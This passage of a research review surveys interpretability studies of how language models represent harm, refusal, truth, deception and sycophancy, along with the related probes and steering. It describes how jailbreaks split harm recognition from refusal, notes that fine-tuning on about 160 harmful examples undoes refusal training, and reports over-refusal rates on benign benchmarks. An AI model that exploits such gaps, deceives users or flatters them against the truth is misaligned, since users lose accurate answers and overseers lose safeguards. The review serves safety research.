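If a model represents harm even when it fails to refuse, developers can use that representation to screen requests. Latent Guard averages the score $s$ across layers at the last token of the request and flags the request if the result is positive. Zhao and colleagues needed only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples to set it up. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier with 8 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of requests that Latent Guard classified correctly, followed by the percentage for Llama Guard 3:

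| Requests | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks with adversarial suffixes | 100 / 100 | 91.0 / 99.2 | 100 / 97.8 |
| Jailbreaks with persuasion | 41.6 / 0 | 65.0 / 6.8 | 75.0 / 17.8 |
| Jailbreaks with prompt templates | 100 / 76.0 | 100 / 50.0 | 53.5 / 91.4 |
| Harmless but refused | 100 / 84.4 | 78.5 / 50.0 | 91.6 / 50.0 |
| Harmful but accepted | 93.9 / 45.5 | 59.3 / 37.3 | 54.6 / 59.4 |

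The last row is the most relevant to whether models recognize harm in the requests they accept. By this measure, Llama 2 nearly always recognized it. But over 40% of these requests scored as harmless in Llama 3 and Qwen2, so these models may often have failed to refuse because they didn't recognize the harm. The exact share depends on using 0 as the threshold, which Zhao and colleagues say may not be the best choice.

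Jailbreaks that used adversarial suffixes usually lowered the refusal score while the harmfulness score stayed positive. Those that used persuasion sometimes lowered the harmfulness score too.

Latent Guard did much worse on text unlike its examples. On a set of harmful text from OpenAI, the Qwen2 version detected only 20% to 51% of the text in each of eight categories, compared with 50% to 94% for Llama Guard 3. Adding a few examples, such as 50, from the relevant category raised this to between 83% and 95%. Without added examples, the Llama 2 version did better, but on another dataset it classified only 35.3% of safe messages correctly. The score seems to measure similarity to particular kinds of harmful request as much as a general concept of harm.

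### How the directions change across layers

How separate the two directions are varies by layer and by model. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, computed both directions at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The cosine between them peaked around layer 12 of 32 and was lowest in the late layers, from about 20 to 28. Qwen2.5 7B had no such middle peak, and the cosine stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 across most of the network. A measurement at one layer can therefore exaggerate or miss the separation, and the best layer to measure in one model may not be the best in another.

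Chua and colleagues used the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts for both directions and changed only the token position. The cosine between the directions therefore measures how much the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts changes from one token to the other. The claim that this contrast changes from harm to refusal depends on earlier tests by Zhao and colleagues, which included requests where harmfulness and refusal did not match.

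Jailbreaks provide some further evidence that the model represents harmfulness and refusal separately. At layer 27 of Llama 3.1 8B, successful jailbreaks that assigned the model a persona activated the harmfulness direction but not the refusal direction. Those that rewrote the request in more innocent terms did the reverse. But the rewritten requests worked even though they activated the refusal direction, so activity along this direction at layer 27 isn't enough to make the model refuse.

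A model can also recognize harm later, while it is replying. Chua and colleagues computed new harmfulness and refusal directions from the first 32 tokens of replies. As the model answered the rewritten requests, the harmfulness reading rose to about the level for openly harmful replies. The model apparently detected harm in its own output that it had missed in the prompt. However, the refusal reading also rose, even though the model was complying, so it's doubtful that the new refusal direction represents a decision to refuse.

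### Training harm and refusal to activate together

If jailbreaks exploit a gap between judging harm and refusing, closing the gap might make a model more robust. This is the aim of HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling. For a harmful prompt, let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine between the activation at the last token of the request and the harmfulness direction, and let $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the corresponding value for refusal at the last template token. The training penalizes the model unless both reach a margin $m$ of 0.5:

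$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

For harmless prompts, it penalizes any positive value of either. Similar terms apply to the reply. Two other terms reward refusals of harmful requests and keep the model's answers to harmless requests close to the original answers.

Chua and colleagues then tested four kinds of jailbreak. A judge model rated how harmful the replies were, on a scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They also measured refusals of benign requests on two benchmarks, XSTest and CoCoNot:

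| Model | Harmfulness of replies | XSTest refusals | CoCoNot refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.430 → 0.092 | 10.9% → 3.5% | 7.4% → 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.632 → 0.133 | 9.1% → 2.6% | 9.4% → 4.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.618 → 0.064 | 4.8% → 6.5% | 2.0% → 7.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.523 → 0.148 | 0.4% → 3.5% | 2.7% → 14.8% |

Average scores for general ability hardly changed. After training, the smaller models mostly refused fewer benign requests, but the larger ones refused more. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on roughly 160 harmful examples removed the protection and returned the model to its original behaviour. Ordinary refusal training was undone about as quickly. Chua and colleagues think HARC is easy to undo because it changes only a small part of the activation space, which is also why it preserves the model's other abilities.

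After training, the harmfulness and refusal directions were closer together in the trained layers and later ones. It isn't clear that this coupling produced the gains, since the penalty raises the two activations separately without requiring one to depend on the other. On Llama 3.1 8B, the version without the activation penalties had an average harmfulness score of 0.233 on three of the jailbreaks, compared with 0.120 for the full method. The penalties therefore helped, but none of the comparisons tested whether strengthening only the refusal activation on harmful prompts would have been enough.

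### Harm and moral judgement

A model can also judge whether an action is right or wrong, and this judgement might influence its refusals. Reblitz-Richardson studied this connection in OLMo-3 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and the reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B.

In GPT-OSS, the cosine between the harmfulness direction and the later refusal direction was 0.16, close to the figure for Llama 2. But the cosine was 0.977 when both directions were measured at the last token of the request, with the activations rescaled, because the two contrasts contained largely the same requests there. It was 0.49 in the model's reasoning before its answer. The cosine can therefore depend more on where researchers measure the directions than on which dispositions the directions are supposed to represent.

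He also built a moral subspace from differences between moral and neutral text in stories, fables and everyday judgements. The harmfulness direction's overlap with this subspace was 0.46 in OLMo-3 and 0.18 in GPT-OSS, on a scale where 1 would mean that the direction lies entirely within the subspace. In OLMo-3, the cosine between the refusal direction and a direction for moral judgement was 0.10. That figure is weak evidence about how the two are related, because activations just before the reply effectively vary in only about 15 dimensions, where a cosine of 0.41 between unrelated directions would not be unusual.

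Activation patching gives a more direct answer. Reblitz-Richardson used 42 pairs of similar requests, such as one about embezzling an employer's funds and one about managing them honestly. He copied activations between the requests in each pair, but only along a chosen number of moral directions. He then measured how much of the effect of copying the whole activation remained in OLMo-3:

| Moral directions copied | Effect on moral judgement | Effect on refusal |
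|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

Copying more moral directions continued to affect moral judgement but not refusal. Copying only the harmfulness direction reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on harm and not on the model's broader moral knowledge.

The first half of this conclusion is too strong, since two-thirds of the effect on refusal did not come from the harmfulness direction. The contrast with moral judgement is also uncertain, because the 95% interval for the overall difference ran from −0.07 to 0.39. These percentages measure movement along the refusal direction, not actual refusals. In a related test, OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of the most harmful requests.

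In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, copying the moral directions reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on moral judgement. Copying the harm direction alone reproduced 59% of the effect on refusal. Ablating the refusal direction also lowered accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to 60.4%, while ablating random directions hardly changed it. In OLMo-3, ablating the refusal direction lowered accuracy by only two points. Weakening refusal might therefore also impair moral judgement in one model but not in another.

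### Recognizing that a question has no answer

Models also need to abstain for reasons unrelated to harm. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, studied mathematics and programming questions that have no valid answer, such as the cotangent of −540°. Models often answer anyway, in this case with 0. They may not recognize that the question is impossible, or they may recognize it and still answer.

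Du and Hu searched 11 models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, for a direction that separates answerable questions from impossible ones. They first removed the 100 directions along which the answerable questions varied most, so that topic and format would interfere less. One direction in the remaining space separated the two sets with an average AUC of 0.939 before the model wrote anything.

The average cosine similarity between this recognition direction and the direction for refusing harmful requests was only 0.087. Without the first step, the average was 0.24 and the highest value was 0.78, but Du and Hu attribute most of this overlap to topic, format and sentence structure. The separation seems to come mostly from pretraining, since the cosine changed by at most 0.11 in six comparisons between a base model and a fine-tuned one.

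The low cosine might only reflect the difference between mathematics and dangerous requests. To test this, Du and Hu built another direction from impossible questions alone, by comparing replies that noticed the problem with replies that didn't. This direction had a cosine of 0.40 with the recognition direction and 0.08 with the direction for refusing harmful requests. This suggests that noticing an impossible question is more closely related to responding properly than to safety refusal, although the relation is only partial.

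Steering supports this for some models. In Mistral 7B, adding the recognition direction made the model treat answerable questions as invalid more often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. The changes were 33 to 44 percentage points larger than those from random directions. Steering also worked for programming questions in Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 14B, but it failed in both directions for mathematics in Qwen3 14B. The models almost never used phrases such as "I cannot", even when they detected the problem.

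Du and Hu conclude that models contain the information they need to abstain but don't pass it to the mechanism for safety refusals. They didn't test whether steering towards safety refusal would make models reject impossible questions. That test matters because Joad and colleagues' direction for incomplete requests increased refusals of harmful requests, even though it had little similarity to some other refusal directions.

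### From judged harm to refusal

Judged harm and refusal can have separate representations and still be parts of the same process. Let $h$ be how harmful a model judges a request to be, and let $u$ stand for other influences on refusal, such as missing information. Suppose the model refuses when

$$r = c\,h + u > 0.5$$

where $c$ is the strength of the connection from judged harm to refusal. For a harmful request with $h = 1$ and $u = 0$, a connection of $c = 1$ gives $r = 1$, so the model refuses. If fine-tuning lowers $c$ to 0.2, then $r = 0.2$ and the model complies, although $h$ is still 1. Raising $h$ directly also raises $r$, but raising $r$ doesn't change $h$. This holds even if the directions for $h$ and $r$ are perpendicular.

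The results from Zhao and colleagues mostly fit this account. Steering a model's activations towards harmfulness can cause refusal, while steering them towards refusal doesn't seem to make the model judge a request as more harmful. Fine-tuning can also remove refusals without removing the model's internal representation of harmfulness. Token order supports the account too, because these models process text from left to right. Activations at the last token of the request can't depend on the template tokens that follow, so any influence between the two positions must run from the request to the template.

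It is less clear how information about harm leads to refusal. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examined a multilingual model and found that harmfulness could be read from its middle layers, along similar directions in English and several Indian languages. The change that accompanied refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harmfulness direction and grew much larger in later layers. However, the effect of adding the harmfulness direction once, at layer 10, faded before the output. Refusal in this model may need a harm signal that persists across layers, or it may depend on information that the measured direction doesn't capture.

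In reasoning models, the written reasoning can also affect whether the model refuses. When Reblitz-Richardson inserted reasoning that called benign requests harmful, GPT-OSS refused all seven he tried. Inserting reasoning that excused harmful requests made it comply with six out of ten, or five in a repeat of the experiment. These samples are small, but they suggest that a model can change its decision after reading the request.

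A stronger test would subtract the harmfulness direction from the model's activations on ordinary harmful requests. If judged harm normally causes refusal, the refusals should disappear, and adding the refusal direction afterwards should restore them without restoring judged harm. The account also predicts that teaching a model to recognize a new kind of harm should make it refuse more requests of that kind, as long as the connection between judged harm and refusal is intact. Training it to refuse less, however, need not make it worse at recognizing harm.

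## Probe and steering studies of truthfulness, honesty and sycophancy

A model can represent a statement as false and still assert it, much as it can represent a request as harmful and still comply. Finding that a model represents truth is therefore not evidence that it is honest. Most studies of truth directions examine only how a model represents statements it reads, while studies of deception and sycophancy also examine what it asserts.

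### Truth directions across layers and tasks

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reviews the early evidence from 2023, when several teams trained classifiers on the activations of models reading true and false statements. Burns and colleagues separated true statements from false ones without using labels, Li and colleagues used labelled examples and linear probes, and Azaria and Mitchell used nonlinear classifiers. Marks and Tegmark found directions that separated true from false statements across topics and sentence structures, and reported that intervening along a difference in means had strong causal effects.

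Levinstein and Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers failed on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." This weakens the case for a single truth direction, which the results above had made look plausible.

Poulis and colleagues tested how such failures depend on the layer. They trained linear probes at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and describe Llama 3.1 8B in most detail. From layer 4 onward, probes trained on simple statements about cities were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. But on negated statements, the probes in layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. In the middle layers, the probes began to work on both kinds.

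A score near 0 is far worse than chance, so it needs an explanation. Bürger and colleagues had proposed that truth involves two directions. One, $t_G$, separates true from false in any sentence. The other, $t_P$, does so for affirmative sentences but points the wrong way for negated ones. Let $\tau$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. In a simple version of their account, the activation is

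$$h = \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

with the two directions perpendicular. A difference in means computed only from affirmative statements is proportional to $t_G + t_P$. The dot product of a negated statement's activation with this direction is

$$\tau\,(t_G - t_P) \cdot (t_G + t_P) = \tau\,\big(\lVert t_G \rVert^2 - \lVert t_P \rVert^2\big)$$

The probe therefore classifies negated statements correctly if $t_G$ is longer and swaps true and false if $t_P$ is longer. The measurements fit this well. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and $t_G$ about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and in the middle layers $t_G$ explained more than $t_P$. A researcher who looked only at layer 7 would wrongly conclude that the model never represents truth in the same way for affirmative and negated statements.

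In the middle and late layers, the probe trained on simple city statements also worked on statements that combined two facts, but it failed on most statements that required counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five cities. Training on a similar task didn't help much. A probe trained on statements that counted two cities scored only 0.57 on the five-city statements, while a probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82. The activations therefore contained information about truth that the two-city probe's direction didn't capture.

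Arithmetic gave a similar result. A probe trained on equations with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, scored an average of 0.96 on the city facts at layer 25, which is good evidence of something common to geography and arithmetic. But the probe did much worse on equations with two or three operations. These harder equations were also longer, so difficulty may not be the only reason.

When Poulis and colleagues asked the model to judge simple city facts by putting "Is the following correct?" before them, the new truth directions were almost perpendicular to the old ones in many layers. But such instructions improved transfer from arithmetic to the city facts, which had been weak without them. Probes trained on one-operation arithmetic scored 1.00 on the city facts, and those trained on two operations scored 0.96. Truth may therefore look more unified when the model is asked to assess it.

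### General and specific directions for truth

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that models have both a general truth direction and directions specific to particular domains, which could explain why truth probes transfer broadly in some cases and fail sharply in others. The general direction was useful for detection, but the domain-specific ones were better for steering.

A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model has $n$ perpendicular unit directions $d_1, \dots, d_n$, one for each kind of truth, and a researcher finds the general direction

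$$g = \frac{d_1 + \dots + d_n}{\sqrt{n}}$$

A probe along $g$ can separate true from false in every domain, because it only has to score true statements above false ones. But adding one unit of $g$ moves the activation by $1/\sqrt{n}$ along each specific direction. With nine domains, steering with $g$ therefore has a third of the effect of steering with the right specific direction. In this example, the general direction would exist and transfer well, even though the model's output depended only on the specific directions.

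The same study found that cosine similarity, adjusted for the variation in activations, predicted how well probes would transfer, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.95. This is encouraging, but it concerns reading truth from activations, and the same measure may not predict steering.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found consistent truth directions only in more capable models, so results from a weak model may understate how unified the representation of truth is in a stronger one. The study didn't test GPT-4 or models of similar capability. It also cautions that its probes may not measure truth itself. For example, a probe might instead detect how plausible a statement is, which usually matches whether it is true.

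### From representing truth to deceiving

A model that reads "The city of Paris is in Australia" isn't lying, even if its activations mark the statement as false. Poulis and colleagues did not analyse what their models said, so their results concern how the models represent truth internally and don't show whether the models are honest. They cite 2023 work by Kevin Liu and colleagues, who documented cases where a truth probe and the model's output disagreed.

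Deception probes are meant to detect when a model misleads someone. According to *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes in 2025 on models instructed to be honest or deceptive. They then tested the probes on cases where a model deceived without being told to, for example about insider trading.

Testing probes on spontaneous deception is important because an instruction to lie leaves its own traces in the activations. A probe that detects only the instruction could do very well on instructed lies but fail when a model decides to deceive by itself. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* extends this test by training probes in both settings and checking transfer between them. It also reports steering experiments, which found that how well a direction detected deception could differ from how well it controlled it.

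A truth direction can't fully explain deception, because a model may mislead the user by leaving out a crucial fact without asserting anything false. The 2026 study therefore examined omission and fabrication separately. It also cites Natarajan and colleagues, who found that different types of deception can have different representations, although some overlap heavily.

In sycophantic lying, a model says something false to agree with the user. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports that post-training (the training that turns a base model into an assistant) made the representation of these lies more distinct from those of other kinds of truth and falsehood. A probe for ordinary lies could therefore miss sycophantic ones, particularly in post-trained models.

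### Agreement, praise and genuine agreement

A model that agrees when a user says that 18 − 12 = 5 might be too inclined to agree in general. If so, reducing that inclination could make it disagree with users who are right. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation by comparing sycophantic agreement with a false claim, genuine agreement with a correct claim, and exaggerated praise of the user.

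They used arithmetic problems and simple facts, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly in at least 80% of 50 attempts under a neutral prompt. This excludes cases where the model agreed with a false claim out of ignorance. They then computed differences in means at the end of the reply, using nine datasets.

In Qwen3 30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10. The similarity then fell to about 0.07 at layer 25 and rose to a moderate level from layer 30. The cosine similarity between the praise direction and either agreement direction stayed below 0.2 throughout. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed a similar pattern.

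Steering also appeared selective. The table gives the change in the target behaviour, followed by the largest change in either of the other two. Both are in percentage points, averaged over layers:

| Direction | Qwen3 30B | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 / 1.0 | 10.4 / 1.5 | 7.1 / 0.6 |
| Genuine agreement | 8.7 / 0.4 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 7.6 / 2.2 |
| Praise | 9.3 / 0.4 | 3.9 / 0.0 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

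Vennemeyer and colleagues call steering at a layer selective if it changes the target behaviour by at least 3 points and by at least three times as much as it changes either of the other two. Between 11% and 63% of layers met this standard, depending on the model and direction.

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem that the two kinds of agreement are separate. Before steering, the models agreed with nearly every correct claim and no false ones, so the researchers steered sycophantic agreement upwards and genuine agreement downwards. A single tendency to agree would have produced the same pattern, because strengthening it could only increase agreement with false claims and weakening it could only reduce agreement with correct ones.

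A harder test, using questions from TruthfulQA, avoids this problem. Before steering, Qwen3 30B agreed with the user's misinformation in 49.8% of its replies and correctly agreed with a true claim in 6.2%. At layer 46, steering against sycophantic agreement lowered the first rate by 4.5 percentage points and the second by 0.2, while steering towards genuine agreement raised them by 0.9 and 2.9 points. This suggests that the two kinds of agreement can be adjusted separately, but the effects are small even at a steering strength of 32, compared with 4 in the main experiment.

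Results were mixed on SYCON-Bench, which tests how well a model resists a false assumption over several turns. Steering towards sycophantic agreement made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 turns for genuine agreement. But both kinds of steering increased the number of times it changed its position by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.10 respectively.

Even if the two kinds of agreement can move separately, they may be built from the same parts. Let $A$ be a direction for agreeing with the user and $T$ a perpendicular direction for the truth of the reply. Genuine agreement then has the activation $A + T$ and sycophantic agreement has $A - T$. Disagreement has $-A + T$ when the model is right and $-A - T$ when it is wrong. If all four cases are equally common, contrasting each kind of agreement with the other three cases gives directions proportional to $A + T$ and $A - T$,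 whose cosine is

$$\frac{\lVert A \rVert^2 - \lVert T \rVert^2}{\lVert A \rVert^2 + \lVert T \rVert^2}$$

In early layers, where the model hasn't yet computed whether the reply is true, $T$ is small and the cosine is close to 1. In layers where $T$ is almost as long as $A$, the cosine is close to 0. Two features, agreement and truth, are therefore enough to explain the cosine's fall from 0.99 to 0.07.

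They can also explain selective steering. Let $a$ be the strength of the model's tendency to agree and $t$ the strength of its tendency to say what is true. Its net tendency to agree is then $a - t$ for a false claim and $a + t$ for a correct one. Steering along $A - T$ raises $a$ and lowers $t$. If both change by one unit, the tendency to agree with false claims rises by two units, while the tendency to agree with correct ones stays the same.

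If the two-part account is correct, sycophantic agreement would have its own direction but not its own mechanism, and strengthening the model's tendency towards truth should reduce sycophancy. Vennemeyer and colleagues describe the relation between sycophantic agreement and honesty as an open question.

The case for treating praise separately is stronger, because its direction differs from those for agreement in every layer. However, the researchers added the praise to the replies, so the direction may partly represent complimentary wording. They tried to limit this with neutral phrases that resemble praise, such as "perfectly adequate".

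### Truthfulness and resistance to pressure

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophancy direction with a truthfulness direction. Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B answered TruthfulQA questions, and the user then expressed doubt with phrases such as "are you sure?" The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if the model changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

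Linear probes could read this behaviour from several parts of the network. In Gemma, accuracy reached 99.6% in the residual stream, but steering there hardly helped. Steering worked better in a small set of attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer. The table gives the percentage of initially correct answers that became wrong:

| Intervention | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
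| None | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| Random directions in attention heads | 45.1 | 42.7 |
| Sycophancy direction in the residual stream | 41.2 | 44.2 |
| Sycophancy directions in attention heads | 34.4 | 25.0 |

The Llama result is convincing because random directions had a much smaller effect. The Gemma result is less convincing. Its percentages are consistent with a test set of 164 questions, a fifth of TruthfulQA. If that was the size, the number of answers that became wrong fell only from 35 out of 86 to 31 out of 90.

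The high probe accuracy is also weak evidence about how the model decides to give in, because a probe could do well by detecting an apology. In the examples, sycophantic replies often begin with one, and the heads with the most accurate probes attended particularly to the user's doubt and to the apology.

To compare sycophancy with truthfulness, Genadi and colleagues used the method of Li and colleagues, who had found truthful directions in individual attention heads. The sycophancy and truthfulness directions in the same head had an average cosine similarity of −0.22. About a third of the 32 heads with the best sycophancy probes were also among the 32 best for truthfulness. Gemma has 272 attention heads, so two random selections of 32 would share about four. But both kinds of probe may work best in the middle layers, which would increase the overlap.

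A cosine of −0.22 is modest, and the overlap accounts for about 5% of either direction's squared length. Some negative similarity is also expected because every sycophantic reply in this experiment was wrong and every contrasting reply was correct, even if giving in to users and getting facts wrong have different causes.

Steering produced a clearer difference in Gemma. Steering towards truthfulness improved the model's accuracy both before and after the user challenged its answer, but it didn't reduce the share of correct answers that the model abandoned. Steering against sycophancy did reduce this share. Genadi and colleagues conclude that truthfulness and resistance to pressure have different mechanisms.

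This counts against the two-part account of sycophantic agreement, in which a stronger inclination towards truth should also help the model resist pressure. But steering towards truthfulness also made more first answers correct, and the model probably had low confidence in many of these extra answers. A challenge would change such answers more easily, so the average rate could stay the same even if the model became more likely to keep the answers it already got right without steering. Comparing only questions that the model answered correctly both with and without steering would avoid this problem.

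Sycophancy steering also did more than help Gemma resist pressure. It raised Gemma's accuracy after the challenge from 42.6% to 53.6%. About 5 of these 11 points came from keeping correct answers, and the other 6 came from correcting wrong ones. In Llama, the entire improvement came from keeping correct answers. Accuracy and deference are therefore more cleanly separated in Llama than in Gemma, although Genadi and colleagues show the direct comparison with truthfulness steering for Gemma.

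### False claims and opinions

Sycophancy about an opinion can't simply be a failure of truthfulness, since the question may have no correct answer. Baez and colleagues therefore compared factual sycophancy with opinion sycophancy. In the factual form, the assistant corrects a false claim, then accepts it when the user objects. In the opinion form, it takes a neutral position, then endorses the user's view.

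GPT-5-mini wrote the opening exchange, and the user then objected with one of ten phrases, such as "No, that's not right." The model under study wrote the next reply. After labelling and balancing the replies, the researchers had 500 sycophantic and 500 independent examples of each form for each model. They trained probes on activations at the end of the reply and measured how well these transferred (AUC):

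| Trained on | Tested on | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | False claims | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| False claims | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinions | Opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinions | False claims | 0.87 | 0.70 |

Steering gave a matching result. The vectors for factual and opinion sycophancy were closely aligned in Gemma but not in Llama, where each had much less effect on the other form than on its own. In Gemma, the rate of factual sycophancy changed by up to 68 points with its own vector and 64 with the other, and the rate of opinion sycophancy changed by up to 80 points with its own vector and 82 with the other. The same two dispositions can therefore look shared in one model and largely separate in another, even when the same researchers use the same method.

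It is less certain what the two forms of sycophancy, about false claims and about opinions, share in Gemma. A classifier that saw only the words of Gemma's replies scored 0.97 on false claims and 0.91 on opinions, almost as well as the activation probes. Gemma often gives in with a phrase such as "You are absolutely right to challenge me!", and a vector that promotes this opening could increase both forms. The shared structure might therefore be an opening that commits the model to agreement. Training the text classifier on one form and testing it on the other would show how much of the transfer comes from wording.

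In Llama, the text classifier scored 0.88 and 0.84, further below the activation probes, so wording explains less of the probes' performance. But the factual vector had a weak effect even on factual sycophancy, and the mismatched vector's effect on it was irregular. If the factual direction was poorly estimated, the two forms of sycophancy could look more separate than they are.

The difference between the models may matter in practice. In Llama, steering with one vector built from both forms of sycophancy reduced factual sycophancy to 11% and opinion sycophancy to 14% before the replies deteriorated too much. Using two vectors with separate strengths reduced them to 9% and 7%. Adjusting two strengths instead of one should bring some improvement anyway, but halving the rate for opinions suggests that distinguishing the two forms is useful.

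### Three modes and the limits of separability

In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) propose three modes of sycophancy, distinguished by motive: passive affiliative (agreeing to preserve warmth), strategic ingratiation (agreeing to win approval) and defensive conflict-avoidant (agreeing to avoid confrontation). They wrote a system prompt for each mode, plus a neutral one, and ran Gemma 2 9B on the same 948 social situations under each of the four prompts. From layer 14 onward, the modes were perfectly linearly separable in the activations at the end of the prompt.

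Perfect separation sounds impressive, but with enough dimensions it is guaranteed. Suppose there are $n$ activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$, each containing $d$ numbers, and someone gives each a label $y_i$ of 1 or −1. A linear classifier with weights $w$ and offset $b$ separates the labels perfectly if

$$w \cdot x_i + b = y_i \quad \text{for every } i$$

These are $n$ equations with $d + 1$ unknowns. If $n \le d + 1$ and the points are in general position (meaning here that no point lies in the flat space through the others), the equations have a solution for any set of labels. For example, a straight line can separate any corner of a triangle from the other two. Likewise, a hyperplane can separate 948 points in general position in 947 or more dimensions, even if the points are labelled at random.

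Each Gemma 2 9B activation consists of 3,584 numbers, so a linear classifier could fit any labels on up to 3,585 activations. The training set contained 3,032, so perfect accuracy on it would not be evidence that the modes exist. The relevant test is accuracy on held-out examples, where a classifier fitted to random labels would do no better than chance.

Jain and colleagues held out a fifth of the situations, with all four versions of each, and the probe still scored 100%. This rules out the trivial explanation, but the probe could still have succeeded without recognizing a motive. Because the training and test sets used the same four system prompts, it only had to detect which prompt the model had read. A probe could presumably do the same for four characters that had nothing to do with sycophancy. Holding out the wording of the system prompts as well as the situations would have been a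 better test.

The prompts also had the model respond in character as a person with the given motive. The resulting directions may therefore resemble persona vectors more than directions for the assistant's own tendency to flatter users.

Another experiment removed the persona prompts and relied on the situations to bring out each mode. Probes trained and tested on these situations reached 96.7% in cross-validation at layer 18. The system prompts can't explain this result, but the subject matter could, because a situation that threatens conflict is described in different words from one that offers flattery. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the separation may come from regularities in the text of the situations.

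Transfer between the two experiments is more informative. Accuracy was poor at first but reached 81.7% at layer 22 after the researchers removed a constant offset between the two sets of activations. With three equally common modes, chance would be 33%. Some information about the modes therefore carries over from explicit personas to situations, but this could be shared vocabulary, such as references to conflict or approval.

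A probe that separates two behaviors well on held-out data doesn't establish that they have separate mechanisms. Baez and colleagues found that a probe could distinguish factual from opinion sycophancy almost perfectly in both of their models (AUCs of 0.99 to 1.00), including Gemma, where steering with either vector had nearly the same effect. Conversations about facts differ from conversations about opinions, so a probe can tell them apart even if the same mechanism produces both kinds of sycophancy.

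The three modes also had much in common. Their average shifts from the neutral-prompt activations had cosine similarities of 0.63 to 0.87. As with Joad and colleagues' refusal directions, the shared baseline alone could produce a cosine of about 0.5, so these values suggest some additional similarity. Jain and colleagues interpret this similarity as a main sycophancy axis, with the differences between modes in smaller components.

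Jain and colleagues' interventions gave little evidence that the three modes have separate mechanisms. They removed up to 32 directions specific to a mode at one layer and measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed. On a scale where 0 is the change from removing random directions and 1 is the change from removing the layer's whole output, no mode scored above 0.07. They also added eight directions to the activations under the neutral prompt. On average, this reproduced 98% of the effect of strategic ingratiation, with a standard deviation of 34 points. The averages for the other two modes were 86% and 40%, but their standard deviations exceeded 200 points, so those averages mean very little. The researchers didn't try to steer the model from one mode to another, which would test more directly whether the modes can be changed separately.

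## Parameter-removal studies of harmful generation, recognition and refusal

Steering and ablation require choosing a direction and where to apply it, and the results often depend on these choices. Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero, which affects every token the model processes, so it needs no direction or token position. Steering shows that a vector can change a behaviour, but the vector may act through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. If removing certain weights eliminates a behaviour, the model was relying on those weights to produce it.

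*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used pruning to test whether models have weights specific to generating harmful content. The main experiments used the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen2.5 32B.

### Choosing the weights

The method starts from a set of harmful replies. The loss $L$ measures how unlikely the model finds a reply, and each weight $W$ gets the score

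$$I(W) = W \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial W}$$

averaged over the replies. Setting $W$ to zero changes it by $-W$, so the loss changes by about $-I(W)$. A negative score therefore means that removing the weight would make the harmful replies less likely. An earlier method by Wei and colleagues ignored the sign, which mixes weights that help to produce harmful text with weights that hold it back.

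Some weights with negative scores also matter for ordinary tasks. Orgad and colleagues therefore compute a second score on benign replies, this time ignoring the sign because they want to protect any weight with a large influence. They prune the set

$$S(p, q) = S^{\text{harm}}(q) - S^{\text{benign}}(p)$$

which contains the top fraction $q$ of weights for harmful replies, minus any that are in the top fraction $p$ for benign ones. For example, a model with four weights might have these scores:

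| Weight | Value | Gradient on harmful replies | Harm score | Benign score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.20 | 0.01 |
| B | −0.8 | 0.3 | −0.24 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| D | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.02 | 0.02 |

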